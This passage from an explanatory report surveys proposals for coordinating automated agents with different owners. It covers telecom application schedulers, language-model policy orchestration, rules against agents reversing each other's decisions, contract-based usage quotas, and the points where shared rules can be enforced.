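One switch could not have achieved the same effect by making this change alone, because routes depend on how a link's cost compares with the others. If one switch had capped its costs at three times the idle value while busy links elsewhere still reported 20 times theirs, its links would have appeared low-cost and attracted the others' traffic. The switches also could not simply have recalculated their routes at different times. Each packet carried only its destination, so switches with different views of the network could have sent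 it in a loop. The engineers could install the same new rule in the switches' software across the network, whereas independent owners would have had to agree on it first.

### Proposals for AI agents with different owners

The 2026 proposals differ in how well tested they are and in whether anyone can enforce them. The best-tested ones come from phone networks, where the applications have different makers but one operator runs the network.

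Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, showed one way to coordinate applications without retraining them. One of their applications sets transmit power and another allocates radio capacity. A separately trained scheduler decides which applications are active under the current conditions. In simulation, this worked better than letting the two run independently, and it worked best when the scheduler could also choose from some simpler applications. The scheduler optimizes the performance measure that the operator selects, so the operator decides which objective takes priority when they conflict.

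*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gave this role to language models. One model admits or rejects new requests, such as keeping a service's delay below 400 milliseconds, and assigns applications to those it admits. If the system misses a target after deployment, a second model looks for the cause and advises the first on the next attempt. In a benchmark with 17 applications and 19 requests, the system using the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B met all its targets in 28.6% more cases than earlier methods and admitted over 15 times as many new requests. The researchers also ran it on a live radio network as a proof of concept.

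However, their test of success could miss an oscillation because it checks whether the average of each measurement over a period is within the permitted range. A delay that alternates evenly between 200 and 500 milliseconds averages 350, so it would pass a limit of 400 despite exceeding it half the time.

Goujon proposes two rules against what he calls resonance between agents. In his example, one agent mistakes a surge of visitors for an attack and blocks them, a second detects less traffic and shuts down servers, and the first then lets the visitors back in. Under his rules, an agent may reverse a decision only if doing so improves its objective by a set threshold, and must get the consent of the other agents concerned before taking any highly critical action. He also applies a minimum wait to most changes in the policies themselves, because changing them too quickly can make a system oscillate.

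The book reports no tests of these rules. In one example, its formula gives an average wait of about 12 seconds for a threshold of 10%. With the other values unchanged, a wait of five minutes, the top of the book's suggested range for finance, would need a threshold of about 1,000%. Goujon therefore says each sector has to calibrate the values for itself. The design is also meant for a single organisation, which can impose the rules on all its agents.

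Reid and colleagues directly address agents with different owners, in a framework they have not tested. They distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments without a central authority. Under common rules, a contract can set usage limits and require joint tests, and the shared platform can enforce part of the contract technically. They cite older research on common land and fisheries, which found that communities can sustain a shared resource with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each violation.

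| Proposal | Evidence so far | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler (Cinemre and colleagues) | simulation | the network operator |
| Language models that admit requests (Li and colleagues) | benchmark and live proof of concept | the network operator |
| Reversal threshold and consent (Goujon) | none | the organisation that runs the agents |
| Usage limits and joint tests (Reid and colleagues) | none for the framework itself | the parties to a contract and their platform |

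For a shared lever, the quota would have to be a share of the combined gain. If the total were 0.8, four agents could each have 0.2, and if a fifth joined, each share would fall to 0.16. The platform couldn't rely on owners' declared gains, because owners benefit from understating them. But it can observe both the errors and the commands, so it could estimate each agent's gain and scale down the commands of any agent that exceeded its share. Limiting only the size of each command would not be enough, because that leaves the gain for small errors unchanged.

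When no one owns the shared actuator, rules can be enforced only at a point that all commands pass through. For example, a stock exchange doesn't own the price of a share, but it can halt trading. An internet link can serve each sender in turn, whatever software they use. An online marketplace could require a minimum time between price changes.

Shops that sell the same product on their own websites share no such point. A law could bind them all, but a voluntary agreement to damp their price changes might be illegal, because competition authorities could treat it as collusion.
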